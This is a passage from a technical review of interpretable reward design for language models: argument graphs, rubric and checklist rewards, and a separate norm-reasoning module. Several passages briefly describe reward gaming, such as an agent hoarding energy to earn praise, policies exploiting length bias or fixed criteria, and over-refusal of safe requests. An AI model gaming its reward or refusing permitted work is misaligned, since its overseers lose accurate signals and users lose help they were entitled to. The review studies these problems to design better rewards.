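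In one of Chaput's examples, an agent has consumed more energy than average. This fact attacks the argument that the agent did not consume too much, so that argument no longer counts in the agent's favour. But if the agent had been short of energy for several time steps, the shortage attacks the objection to its consumption, and the original argument counts again.

Chaput compared five formulas for turning the counts into a single number. The table applies four of them to a graph with four arguments on each side. Here, p is the number of accepted arguments for the behaviour and c is the number of accepted arguments against it.

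| Formula for the reward | 3 for, 0 against | 4 for, 0 against | 3 for, 3 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| p / (p + c), or 0.5 if both are zero | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| p/4 − c/4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 + p/8 − c/8 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1 + p) / (1 + c), but at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top formula gives the same reward for three arguments in an agent's favour as for four. The bottom one gives the full reward whenever there are at least as many arguments in favour as against. The two in the middle count every argument, but an agent can reach 1 only if all the favourable arguments can hold at once. The remaining formula divides by the largest number of arguments that the judge has accepted together so far, so the same behaviour can earn less late in training than at the start. Designers still have to decide how much an accepted argument adds to the reward, because the debate only determines which arguments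 are accepted.

The four judges' rewards must then be combined into one. Averaging them lets a good score for affordability make up for a poor one for inclusiveness. Taking the lowest reward makes the agent work on whichever value it respects least, but if a badly designed graph never gives more than 0.2, the agent may get no feedback on the other three values. As a compromise, Chaput picks one judge's reward at random, with a probability proportional to how far it falls short of 1. Given rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the program picks the lowest 75% of the time.

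The experiments used grids of 26 and 101 buildings. In some experiments, judges joined or left partway through, to imitate a society whose values change. The agents ended with an average reward above 0.9 in every scenario, with every formula and every method of combining judges.

This shows that agents can learn from a reward made of arguments, which is what Chaput set out to test. It doesn't show that people would approve of the behaviour, because the scores came from the same judges that were being tested. The scores are also weak evidence about which formula is best. Three formulas, including the third in the table, scored slightly higher, but some of the gap reflects the scale rather than the behaviour, because the second formula never gives a higher score than the third for the same accepted arguments.

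An advantage of hand-written graphs is that designers can correct them when they reward the wrong behavior. Chaput imagines an agent that hoards energy to earn praise for giving it away a step later. A designer can add an argument that the agent stored a lot of energy just before, and have it attack the argument for praise. Since every reward comes from the same graph, this change corrects all later rewards. Chaput expects lawyers, ethicists and perhaps lay users to find such graphs easier to read and edit than written rules, but did not test this with anyone.

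Counting arguments also misses small improvements. Suppose an argument counts in a building's favor when the building uses no more than 10% above the average. If the building goes from 20% above to 12% above, its reward stays the same, so the agent gets no signal that it is improving. An ordinary numerical reward would reflect the change. Chaput suggests giving the arguments weights, so that an attack can weaken an argument without eliminating it.

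Alcaraz (2026), who helped to build AJAR, raises other objections in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calling the system's way of combining the judges "largely arbitrary" and pointing out that each judge considers only its own value. An argument about cost can therefore never counter one about comfort. Chaput had defended this separation because it lets designers add or remove a value without rechecking the other graphs. Alcaraz also objects that a single combined reward lets an agent make up for a broken norm by doing its task well. That may be acceptable for moral values, which often call for compromise, but not for norms that count as obligations.

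Writing the graphs is also laborious, because designers have to foresee the exceptions to each norm and the reasons that cancel those exceptions. Alcaraz considers this a serious limit on scale and proposes an algorithm that extracts such arguments from records of behaviour.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

A condition like "consumed more than the average" works in a simulation that already reports consumption as a number, but free text has no such measurements. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to write the arguments and rate how convincing each one is, and uses a formula only for the verdict. Given a factual claim, the model writes one argument for it and one against, then gives each a base score in response to a second prompt. DF-QuAD combines these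 scores into a strength for the claim, which counts as true if its strength exceeds 0.5. In a larger version, each of the two arguments has its own supporting argument and attacking argument.

One of the claims is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model classified it as false both when answering directly and when reasoning step by step. In the argumentative version, the model generated a supporting argument with a base score of 0.85 and an attacking one with 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75, which counts as true. But the two arguments nearly cancel out, and would have moved the claim only from a neutral 0.5 to 0.575. To end at 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, a score the model assigned directly.

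Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims with up to eight language models, for 22 combinations in total. With a single layer of arguments, accuracy was higher in 21 of them when the model estimated the claim's base score than when that score was set to 0.5. On medical claims, GPT-4o scored 0.83 with the estimate and 0.74 without it, while asking GPT-4o directly for the answer gave 0.85. With the estimate, the method did about as well overall as step-by-step reasoning. A good part of that accuracy evidently came from the model's initial estimate, which no argument in the graph explains.

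The 2024 paper also defines contestability precisely. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, as with an objection to an objection, and against the claim if the number is odd. Raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side must never lower the claim's strength, and raising that of an argument against the claim must never increase it. The same rule applies to adding a new argument. Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD satisfies both conditions. In one example, the system wrongly rejects a claim, and the verdict changes to true after a user notices a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowers its base score from 0.9 to 0.5.

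The guarantee covers the direction of a change, not its size. If one supporter already has a strength of 1, the combined support is also 1, so adding another supporter has no effect. The guarantee also holds for bad objections, so a user can make a correct verdict wrong by adding one.

The bigger difficulty for training is that the correction applies to only one claim. AJAR's judges use the same graph for every action, but a language model writes a new graph each time and may repeat the fallacy in the next one. Correcting thousands of rewards one by one is impractical, so the model that writes and scores the arguments has to be improved through training.

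### Training through the formula

Inference-time argumentation, which Freedman and colleagues at Imperial College London published in May 2026, trains both the writing and the scoring of arguments. It starts from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight language model. A generator writes as many short arguments for and against a claim as it considers valid. A base-score model then reads the claim with one argument at a time and scores that argument from 0 to 1. The claim itself always starts at 0.5, so the model's prior opinion of the claim can no longer affect the result through the starting score.

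There is only one layer of arguments, so DF-QuAD moves the claim's score up or down from 0.5 by half the difference between combined support and combined attack. With thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3, a claim counts as true when support exceeds attack by at least a third, false when attack exceeds support by at least a third, and uncertain otherwise.

The base-score model first learns to reproduce the scores that the untrained language model gives when prompted. In the main phase, it learns only from the labels of the claims, so nobody has to rate the arguments. The program scores the arguments and computes the claim's strength. The loss is the squared difference between that strength and a target of 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the loss, and it adjusts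 the model to reduce the loss.

If a true claim has supporters scored at 0.8 and 0.5 and an attacker scored at 0.6, its strength is 0.65 and the loss is (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12. The slope of the loss is −0.175 for the stronger supporter, −0.07 for the weaker one and +0.35 for the attacker. Training therefore raises the scores of both supporters and lowers the attacker's. The attacker has the steepest slope because it is the only one, whereas each supporter reduces the effect of the other. The calculation does not depend on the quality of the arguments, so training lowers the score of an objection to a true claim even when the objection is sound. Over many claims, the model has to find features of arguments that go with correct verdicts, and quality is only one such possible feature.

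The generator then trains with GRPO while the base-score model stays fixed. The reward is 100 when the claim's strength is in the correct range and decreases linearly with distance outside it. For a true claim, a strength of 0.65 gives a reward of 95, 0.5 gives 50 and 0 gives −100. If the program cannot divide an output into supporting and attacking arguments, the reward is −1,000.

### How much the training helped

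Freedman and colleagues trained on 1,000 claims and tested on two other collections, TFU and AVeriTeC. TFU has 750 claims, divided almost equally among true, false and uncertain. The uncertain ones come from public controversies, such as whether robots in manufacturing lead to better products. AVeriTeC has 1,746 real-world claims. Most of these are false, so the score is the average of the accuracies on the three labels. A system that always answered "false" would therefore get 0.33.

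| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments with prompted base scores | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Arguments with a base-score model after the first phase | 0.588 | 0.410 |
| The same after training through the formula | 0.677 | 0.460 |
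| Trained generator with prompted base scores | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Trained generator with the best base-score model | 0.668 | 0.458 |

Training through the formula raised accuracy from 0.588 to 0.677 on TFU and from 0.410 to 0.460 on AVeriTeC. The best direct predictors reached 0.659 and 0.485, respectively. The argumentative system's lead on TFU could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval (0.643 to 0.712) overlaps with that of the best direct predictor (0.624 to 0.692). Still, the system roughly matches direct prediction and lets readers trace its verdicts, which is most of what its designers wanted.

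The gain depended heavily on which model wrote the training arguments. In the rows above, the base-score model learned from arguments by GPT-5, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B wrote them, the same training raised accuracy only from 0.583 to 0.588 on TFU and from 0.408 to 0.415 on AVeriTeC, although it covered about twice as many claims. Repeating the experiment with one of Google's Gemma models also produced smaller gains. The best trained scorers improved on untrained argumentation by 2.5 points on TFU and 3.4 on AVeriTeC, but direct answers were still more accurate on both.

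Training the generator helped slightly when prompting supplied the base scores, but slightly reduced accuracy when combined with the best base-score model. Freedman and colleagues suspect that the generator began to write arguments unlike those the fixed base-score model had learned from. The reinforcement learning set-up may also have contributed. GRPO compared only two outputs per claim, and in its standard form it divides their difference in reward by the spread of the group. With two outputs, the better one then gets the same credit however large its lead, so the graded reward is reduced to a ranking. The generator took 11 hours to train, compared with about ten minutes for the main phase of the base-score model.

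The choice of thresholds also affects accuracy. Using 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 1/3 and 2/3 changed the accuracy of the systems with a trained generator by up to four points, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The arguments themselves may also be false, because the system does not look anything up, so a verdict can follow correctly from an argument that is plausible but made up.

### Better verdicts, worse scores

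Freedman and colleagues tested whether a higher base score indicates a better argument, as a person inspecting one of these graphs would naturally assume. They had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, then measured how closely the base scores followed that order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The untrained language model reached 0.878, while the base-score model with the best accuracy on TFU reached 0.709. Training through the formula had improved the verdicts but made the scores a poorer guide to quality. This is unsurprising because the loss rewards only correct verdicts.

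Two extra losses can restore the order. One penalises the model when a better argument doesn't score at least 0.1 higher than a worse one. The other penalises it for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. With both losses, agreement with the intended order rose to 0.921, but accuracy on TFU fell to 0.584, about where it had been before training through the formula. Accuracy on AVeriTeC barely changed.

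This result is awkward for a contestable reward. A user may be right that a weak argument should not have a score of 0.9, but correcting the score could make the verdict worse, because the model had learned to use it for another purpose.

The extra losses do not always lower accuracy, however. When Freedman and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy, accuracy on TFU was 0.681 without the extra losses and 0.680 with them. For the base-score model that learned from Qwen3-8B's arguments, the extra losses raised agreement with the order from 0.525 to 0.944 and accuracy on AVeriTeC from 0.415 to 0.471. GPT-5 wrote the ranked arguments for both training and testing, so some of the improvement in agreement may come from learning GPT-5's standard for a weak argument.

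### From true claims to preferred answers

Inference-time argumentation learns from labels that mark claims as true or false, not from human preferences. Advice on writing to a professor has no such label, so the data records only which of two replies somebody preferred.

The method could be adapted by having the generator produce arguments for and against the claim that a reply serves the student well, and using the strength of that claim as the reply's reward. The rewards for the two replies would enter the Bradley-Terry loss, and the correction would pass back through both debates to the base scores. The strengths would need to be rescaled. They lie between 0 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 1, and the predicted probability of a preference could never exceed 0.73, however obvious the choice. Multiplying every strength by 5 would raise that limit above 0.99.

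When two replies are scored in separate debates, one could also win because the generator produced more supporting arguments for it. One supporting argument with a strength of 0.5 provides a combined support of 0.5, while three such arguments provide 0.875. This effect would favour long replies, and the policy could exploit it. Making the generator address the same points for both replies would help.

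The base scores would also have to express somebody's priorities. One student may care about politeness and another about brevity, so the same argument deserves a different score for each. The 2026 paper *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* addresses how to derive these scores from user preferences. Freedman and colleagues leave it to future studies with human participants to test whether the scores match what people think of the arguments.

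*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* uses preferences but no argumentation semantics. It trains a policy to choose treatments for patients with sepsis. One network selects facts from the patient's record to support the policy's treatment, and another selects facts to support the treatment that an ordinary policy would choose. They take turns until each has revealed three facts. A judge model, trained on preference labels, then compares the treatments using only those six facts. The policy gains 5 points if its treatment wins and loses 5 if it does not, and training combines this with the usual reward for treating patients well. The judge came to favour the new policy's decisions, and performance barely dropped. A doctor who disputes a reward can see which six facts the judge used, but not how it weighed them.

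## Building the reward from explicit rules

Much of the AI industry wants rewards that people can read but sees no need for formal graphs of arguments when a checklist is simpler. Developers list what a good answer does and does not do. A language model checks each answer against every item, and a formula adds up the weighted results. Someone who disagrees with a reward can look for an item that the model misjudged or a weight that seems too high.

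A fixed list is also easy to correct. As with AJAR's hand-written graphs, one change applies to every later reward.

### Sparrow and OpenAI's rule-based rewards

An early example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". In one task, raters picked the best of several replies, which supplied preference labels for one reward model. In another, each rater received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether Sparrow did. A second reward model learned from these records to estimate the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, the reward combined the preference score with the average of the rule scores.

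When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone made its replies more popular but made it break rules more often. The rule-based reward did not help with some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that this is partly because, to protect the raters' well-being, they collected less data on these rules.

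OpenAI replaced most of the human rule-checking with a language model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split the company's example safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, and a few scores computed from them, become the features φ1, …, φN in a linear formula:

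total reward = learned reward + w1 × φ1 + … + wN × φN

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer that complied. They then fitted the weights so that better answers got a higher total reward than worse ones. Because there are only about 20 weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 answers, which were used to tune the grader's prompts.

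Researchers on the team then judged the trained chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences about helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| The same plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness preferences plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules did better than the human safety labels mainly because the labels made the chatbot refuse too much. Compared with training on helpfulness alone, the rules raised the combined score by only 1.3 points, not much more than the margin of error for that gain.

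A reward model trained on human labels can fail to learn an instruction in the policy. In Mu and colleagues' first attempt with human labels, the chatbot refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had followed their instructions, but the data contained too few examples of a refusal ranked low on a safe request, and the team had to add some by hand. A rule against refusing safe requests penalises the refusal directly, so the penalty does not depend on the mix of examples.

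The method depends on the grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues also expect rules to work less well for qualities that are hard to spell out, such as what makes an essay good, and suggest leaving those to the learned reward. OpenAI has used the method since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

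### The rubric formula

Sparrow and OpenAI's chatbots had one policy for all conversations. Later systems often use a rubric written for a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the general formula:

reward = (w1 × c1 + … + wk × ck) / (w1 + … + wk)

Here, cj is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wj is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.

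One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Recommending about 150 milliequivalents has a weight of 5, and failing to mention the risk of correcting the acidosis too quickly has a weight of −1. If these were the only two criteria, the weights would add up to 4. An answer with the right dose and the warning would get 5/4 = 1.25, and one with the right dose but no warning would get (5 − 1)/4 = 1. An answer with only the warning would get 0, and one with neither would get −0.25.

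The formula is meant to put all prompts on the same scale, so a reward above 1 is awkward. Gunjal and colleagues therefore phrase faults as positive criteria in their experiments. If "mentions the risk" earns 1 point, the four answers get 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0. The two versions' rewards differ only in offset and scale, and standard GRPO removes both differences.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria from reference answers, then used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. HealthBench favours this kind of training because its answers are also graded by rubric. But the method also gained 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which isn't graded that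 way.

The comparison doesn't show that rubrics beat ordinary RLHF, because it didn't include a reward model trained on human choices. The reference answers also account for part of the gain. In a smaller experiment, training on direct ratings gave 23.9% on HealthBench, or 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer. Rubrics gave 32.0% without reference answers and 35.9% with them, while the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%.

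Whether the formula itself contributes anything is less clear. In the best version, the judge instead reads the whole rubric and gives a single score, which makes the weighing as opaque as before. Writing good criteria seems to matter more than weighting them, since removing the labels that mark some criteria as more important raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the criteria about faults left the score unchanged at 37.2%.

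### Checklists against learned reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the comparison missing from Gunjal and colleagues' work. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a language model read several answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned these into yes-or-no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. A large judge model then scored two new answers on every question. A small program helped with questions that code could check, such as whether a text contains three commas. The answer with the higher weighted average counted as the preferred one.

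The researchers used these labels to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For comparison, they repeated the training with labels from two leading learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
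| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved every score. They did best on the first three tests, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Skywork did better on the last two, which use more general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was wide. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since checklists were better for teaching a model to follow instructions but not for everything people like in an answer.

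The learned reward models were also better at predicting which answer in a pair was preferable. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of this ability, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time, ArmoRM 90.5% and the checklists 71.4%. This is probably because the checklists came from the user's instruction. If the instruction asks for something harmful, a list of what it requires will reward an answer that complies. The researchers say they did not design the method to replace safety training.

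Grading the full set took about four days on eight high-end processors because every answer was read against every question. Cutting the number of repeated scores from 25 to 5 saved more than half the time, with some loss of accuracy.

### Extracting rules from preferences

Neither approach uses preference data to write the rules. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) instead extracts them from preference labels and uses them alongside a reward model trained on the same kind of data. Unlike argumentative reward learning, it gives the reasons behind the choices in plain language.

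DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, extracts the rules in three stages. It first receives two answers, is told which one was preferred, and explains why. It then turns each chain of reasoning into general rules. Finally, it merges the rules from all the examples and removes duplicates, which typically leaves 1–2% of the rules. From 256 examples in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model supplied the preferences, it produced 25 rules. One is to validate answers against the context provided, and another is to adhere strictly to the format the user specified.

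During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, checks whether an answer satisfies each rule. Wang and Xiong multiply the share of rules satisfied by 10, subtract 7.5 and add the result to the learned reward. Each of the 25 rules is therefore worth 0.4 points. If the reward model rates answer A one point above answer B, B must satisfy at least three more rules than A to score higher overall. The GRPO runs sampled only two answers per prompt, so only their order counted, and the rules could influence training mainly by reversing it.

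The experiments used Llama-3-8B as the policy. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges the policy's answers against GPT-4's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate on UltraFeedback against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 10.8% | not applicable |
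| GRPO with the learned reward | 15.1% | 75.9% |
| The same with a length penalty | 16.2% | 76.1% |
| The same with settings tuned to control length | 16.8% | 75.9% |
| AutoRule | 21.6% | 77.2% |
| AutoRule without the conciseness condition | 16.5% | 74.6% |

AutoRule beat plain GRPO by 6.5 points and the best baseline by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval. Its lead on UltraFeedback was only about one point. On a set of multi-turn questions, with rules extracted from similar questions, it scored 7.85 out of 10, compared with 7.68 for plain GRPO. All of that gain came from the second turn. Checking the rules increased training time from 4 hours to 15.

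The bottom row of the table complicates the explanation. In the main version, the verifier must answer "no" unless the response both satisfies the rule and is concise, so a long-winded answer can fail all 25 rules. Without the conciseness requirement, the win rate fell to 16.5%, slightly below that of the best method with no rules, and to 14.5% when Wang and Xiong also removed the scaling. A preference for short answers is not enough by itself, since the length penalty reached only 16.2%. A run in which the verifier judged only conciseness would have shown how much the content of the rules adds.

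The verifier is also somewhat unreliable. Wang and Xiong ran it 100 times on each of 36 responses, with some randomness in its output. On average, about 83% of its answers to the same question agreed with the majority. They consider this highly consistent, but roughly one answer in six differed from the majority, and the majority answer could also be wrong.

To test for reward hacking, Wang and Xiong trained on the whole dataset twice and looked for the point where more training made the answers worse. On UltraFeedback, plain GRPO and the version with a length penalty began to decline after step 52. AutoRule held steady, but so did GRPO with tuned settings, which used no rules. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about five points ahead of all three. Each measurement used only 128 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a margin of error of about seven points, and AutoRule's consistent lead over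 many checkpoints is better evidence than the final gap.

### Giving less weight to unreliable rules

AutoRule counts every rule equally, although its rules differ in quality. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the best rule agreed with the preference label 85.5% of the time and the worst 66.6%. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a low-compute way to find the weaker rules.

Li and colleagues had a language model rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they measured how often the ratings favoured the answer that people had preferred. They also calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy matched people's preferences less often. The correlation was −0.84 in one of the two datasets and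 −0.96 in the other, though each figure rests on only ten rules. They suggest that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing.

ENCORE therefore gives a rule with entropy H a weight proportional to exp(−H/2), scaled so that the weights sum to 1. For two rules with entropies of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The weights need no training and are easy to inspect. A separate reward model learns to predict the ten ratings, and the final reward is their weighted sum.

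Li and colleagues also offer a proof that a rule with the highest possible entropy would get almost no weight if the weights were learned with the Bradley-Terry loss. But the proof assumes that such a rule does not rate better answers above worse ones, which does not follow from maximum entropy. If half of all answers are good and half are bad, a rule that spreads the good ones evenly over the top half of the scale and the bad ones evenly over the bottom half has maximum entropy and ranks every good answer above every bad one. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and is useless, yet ENCORE would give it the largest weight. The method relies on a pattern in the ten rules tested, and developers would need to check that it holds for theirs.

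On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE chose the better answer 88.5% of the time. Equal weights gave 85.5%, and the better of two reward models that learned a single score gave 82.7%. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the reward, so it remains open whether better weights lead to better behaviour.

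### Rubrics in 2026

Researchers have adopted rubrics quickly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares 19 methods, most of them from 2026, including four for agents that carry out tasks and four for images or audio. Another survey, *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), lists uses in medicine, law, science, mathematics and programming, as well as public datasets with more than 100,000 rubrics each. Some newer methods rewrite the rubric during training, because a policy can learn to satisfy fixed criteria without getting better.

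Rubrics are attractive mainly because many tasks have no answer a program can check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) brings in subject experts for such tasks, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also addresses. Rubrics can also help when checkable answers exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right, and reports that combining rubrics with answer-checking worked better than either alone.

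These surveys count methods rather than products, so they provide little evidence of how many commercial models depend on rubrics. But companies have done much of the research. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, and part of the checklist research took place at Apple.

### Exceptions and rules that cancel other rules

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount whatever else is true. A single weight therefore can't handle a criterion such as "refuses the request", which should raise the reward if the request is harmful and lower it if the request is harmless.

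Mu and colleagues solve this problem before computing the sum. They sort each request into one of three classes, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy, and each class has its own weights. Sparrow's developers wrote some exceptions into the rules themselves. For example, the rule against financial advice allows general questions about investment. Such exceptions are easy to read, but a neural network determines whether they apply, and the resulting score doesn't show whether the network took them into account.

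Rules can also conflict where no one planned an exception. One of AutoRule's 25 rules is to seek clarification when a question is ambiguous, and another is to anticipate the user's needs so that no follow-up is necessary. For an ambiguous question, a reply that asks what the user means satisfies only the first rule, and a thorough answer based on a guess satisfies only the second. If the two replies do equally well on the other rules, they get the same rule score, and the learned reward model's score determines which one gets the higher reward.

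In an argumentation framework, the developer could add an argument that the question is ambiguous and have it attack the demand for a complete answer. Only the reply that asks for clarification would then earn the reward. If the user had said, "Just give me your best guess", a further argument could attack the one about ambiguity, and the demand for a complete answer would count again. With a sum, the developer has to foresee each combination of circumstances that matters and write a separate criterion for it. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, although most would not need a criterion.

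Some rubric systems go beyond a plain sum. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes methods that let a safety criterion veto the reward, give a reward only if an answer meets every criterion, or check the reasoning only after the facts turn out to be correct. Developers code each of these relations by hand, and the survey lists how to represent priorities and dependencies between criteria as an open problem. A safety veto works like an argument that attacks every reason in the answer's favour, but nothing can attack the veto itself unless the developer has also coded an exception to it.

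## Keeping norms in a separate reasoning module

The vetoes, rubrics and argument graphs described so far all end in a single number that training tries to increase. Some researchers think this is a mistake because it merges two different questions, what a system may do and what it is good at. A sufficiently helpful reply can then make up for revealing a secret, the kind of trade-off that Alcaraz objected to in AJAR. These researchers would have a program reason about norms outside the reward and limit the kinds of act open to the policy, which then does its job as well as it can within those limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use formal reasoning about norms to produce training data, whereas in this approach the reasoning continues after training and affects every decision.

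### The flattening problem

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) set out this position in detail in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. GRACE is a design for wrapping almost any AI agent, including a language model trained by RLHF, in a layer of explicit moral reasoning. It responds to what they call the "flattening problem", which is that current systems compress the pursuit of goals, the norms that limit it and the balancing of the two into a single policy.

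They trace four faults to this. The reasons for a decision are hidden. Norms that exist only implicitly in a network tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision have nothing specific to challenge. Safety checks have to cover the whole policy, because no separate part of it handles norms.

A rubric partly addresses the complaint that decisions are hard to challenge, since people can dispute its items. But after training, the policy acts without the rubric, and whatever it learned from, say, a rule about secrets is spread across its weights.

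GRACE therefore divides each decision between a moral module, which determines the permissible kinds of act, and a decision module, which contains the original agent and picks a concrete action. A guard then blocks the action if it fits none of the permissible kinds. The moral module uses descriptions such as "report a risk of harm" because people have reasons to report risks or protect privacy, not to produce a particular string of words. Recognising which description fits an act is a separate problem.

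### Reasons as defaults with priorities

The moral module builds on the work of the philosopher John Horty, who treats reasons as defaults. A default links a fact to an act that the fact favours. Horty's theory uses a set of facts, a set of defaults and a priority order over the defaults. A default applies when its fact is true, but a higher-priority default that also applies overrides it if the two favour incompatible acts. The order can be partial, so some pairs of defaults may be unranked. The theory resembles a Dung framework with ranked arguments, except that every default has content that a program can match to a situation.

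Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with two defaults, to protect private information about the patient and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second outranks the first. A depressed patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the privacy default applies, because the patient's location is private, so the assistant does nothing.

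An adviser who sees this objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module has no default that treats foreseeable harm as a reason to report, so it adds one and ranks it above the default for privacy. If the same message arrives again, the reason to report defeats the reason for confidentiality.

In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. The risk of harm still defeats privacy, but neither the risk nor the patient's wish has priority over the other.

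| Message | Defaults that apply | Permissible acts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to self-harm, before the correction | Privacy | Protect the location |
| Same message, after the correction | Privacy, risk of harm | Report the risk |
| Same message with a request not to intervene | Privacy, risk of harm, patient's wish | Report the risk or follow the wish |

The priority settles the conflict between confidentiality and harm in a way that anyone can read and dispute. In the harder case, until an adviser ranks the two reasons, the opaque neural network that the design was meant to constrain decides whether to call for help. Jahn and colleagues see some advantage in this, because the network can estimate how real the danger is and whether intervening would help.

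The rules as written also leave a gap in the last case. The reason to report defeats the privacy default even if the assistant then follows the patient's wish and reports nothing. Protecting the location is no longer among the acts passed to the guard, so the assistant could honour the wish and still give the location to somebody with no need to know it. One repair would be to let a reason defeat another only when the system acts on the first.

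### Feedback that gives a reason

The adviser corrects the system by stating what it did, what kind of act the adviser expected, and why. In the example, the assistant did nothing, but it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable.

The correction specifies the feature that mattered, so it applies to other foreseeable harms without affecting harmless conversations. A preference label for the same event would not give the reason, as with the advice about the professor, and a reward model could fit the label by rewarding any mention of the emergency services. If an adviser can choose from 50 kinds of reason and 50 kinds of act, they select one of 2,500 possible rules with each correction, but only one of two replies with each label.

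A correction also helps to locate the fault. The moral module can check which acts it had permitted. If reporting was not among them, the module's theory needs revising. If the list of permitted acts was right, the decision module chose badly and the guard failed to stop it. A preference label lowers the reward of the bad reply in either case, so it does not distinguish between the two faults.

But preference labels contain information that corrections lack. The adviser responds only to impermissible acts, so the system learns nothing about which of two permissible replies is clearer or kinder. When the adviser is silent, they may have approved of the act or may not have seen it. Reason-giving feedback could therefore supplement preference labels but probably not replace them.

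GRACE's rule for learning from a correction is also rather crude, because it ranks the new default above every default that applied in the criticised case. If the patient's first message had also included a wish not to talk about family, the wish default would have applied too, and the correction would have ranked the risk of harm above patients' wishes in general. The assistant would then have had to report the risk in the later case because of an unrelated remark about family.

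### What the implementations showed

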